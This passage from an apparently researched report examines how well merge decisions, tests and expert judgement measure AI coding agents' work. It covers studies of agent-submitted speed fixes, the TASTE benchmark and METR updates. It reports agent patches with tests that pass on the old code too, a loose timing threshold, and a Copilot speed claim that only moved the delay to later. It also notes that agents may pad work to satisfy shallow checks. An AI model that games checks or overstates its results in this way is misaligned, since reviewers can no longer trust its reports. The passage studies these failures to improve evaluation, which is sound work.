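The tests submitted with the fixes rarely checked the improvement. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too, so passing them did not show that the fix had made any difference. Another fix came with a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 41 microseconds in the old code, so the test would fail only if the operation became more than 2,000 times slower.

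The 30 fixes are not a representative sample, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that changed a test and that they could build and measure without resources such as a network or a database. The share that failed to deliver may therefore be higher or lower among all merged fixes. The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed gain in only 6. But they selected and measured these differently, so the two results can't be compared to tell whether maintainers tend to merge the better fixes.

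Many merges involved little review. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also merged its fix. In 209 of these, they merged it within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comment from a person.

Acceptance also depends on who submits a change. In the crewAI project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days because of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

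Merge decisions in real projects therefore reflect trust and permissions as well as code quality. METR's blind review reduces the influence of both, but its maintainers still rejected almost a third of the human patches. Neither merge decisions nor blind reviews are reliable enough to be treated as the correct answer for a single patch, although blind reviews of many patches can still show a large average gap.

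### Tasks that need judgement

A maintainer who wrongly believes a program has become faster can discover the mistake by timing it. For some other kinds of work, expert opinion is the only standard available at delivery.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covers both kinds of work. Its main conclusion is that AI models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

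Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Its two examples are designing a new evaluation of AI models, which METR's researchers then score, and grading philosophical arguments.

Programs can check only a small part of an evaluation's design. Suppose a model proposes a test of whether agents notice mistakes in their instructions. A program can confirm that the test runs, that a correct response passes and that an empty one fails. It cannot determine whether the mistakes are realistic, whether an existing test already measures the same thing, or whether the results would help anyone make a decision.

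A model's grading of arguments is easier to score, because researchers can compare its grades with ratings people gave beforehand. METR (2026) included a dataset of rated arguments among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5. The model's score depends on how good the human ratings are.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make such human judgements more reliable. Their benchmark consists of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only judgements they were strongly confident about. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points,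 so the model did clearly worse than people would, and there is only weak evidence that it does better than guessing.

Removing the uncertain judgements makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the closest decisions, where good judgement may matter most. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have led to better research. Someone would have to carry out both projects to learn that, which could take months and still not give a clear answer.

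Results on verifiable tasks are therefore a poor guide to these abilities. When METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", it limited the statement to verifiable tasks. Its main evidence was a contest to train a small language model quickly, together with information from Anthropic.

### Which missing qualities could become checks

Several of the faults that maintainers and researchers found in passing code are suitable for automatic checks. Others can be checked only in part.

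| Missing quality | Possible check | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own tests detect the problem | Run them on the old code, where at least one should fail | Whether they cover the cases that matter |
| Correct formatting and types | Run the project's own style and type checks | Very little |
| Documentation | Confirm that it exists and run its examples | Whether it is clear |
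| Speed | Time the old and new code repeatedly on several sizes of input | Which sizes matter in practice |
| No unintended changes | Run both versions on many generated inputs and list the differences | Which differences are intended |
| Readable code that suits the project | Limit the size of the patch, or have an AI judge apply a rubric | Most of the verdict |
| A change worth making | None in general | Almost everything |

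Some of these checks work better as a report to a reviewer than as a pass/fail test. When Qi and colleagues ran the old and new code on generated inputs, the results differed for 24 of the 30 merged fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless, so a rule that failed every patch with a difference would have rejected all ten.

Turning a quality into a check also changes what agents do. METR noted in its first study that many individual faults, such as missing documentation, would be easy to correct if someone pointed them out. An agent that can run a check for documentation will probably add it without being told, but if the check only confirms that the text exists, a few useless sentences will pass.

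The last row of the table is the hardest to automate. In one change that Qi and colleagues studied, the agent Copilot postponed some slow loading until a program received its first command. According to Copilot, this cut the initial loading time from about 170 to 13 milliseconds. The maintainer rejected the change because every session begins with that command, so users would wait just as long. The change would have passed a test of the initial loading time. Timing a whole session would have exposed the problem, but somebody had to know how people use the program to write that test.

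The same is true outside programming. A program can catch corrupted files like those in the Remote Labor Index, but no one has yet written a rule that a program could use to pick out the human-made models in BrickBench, as people did.
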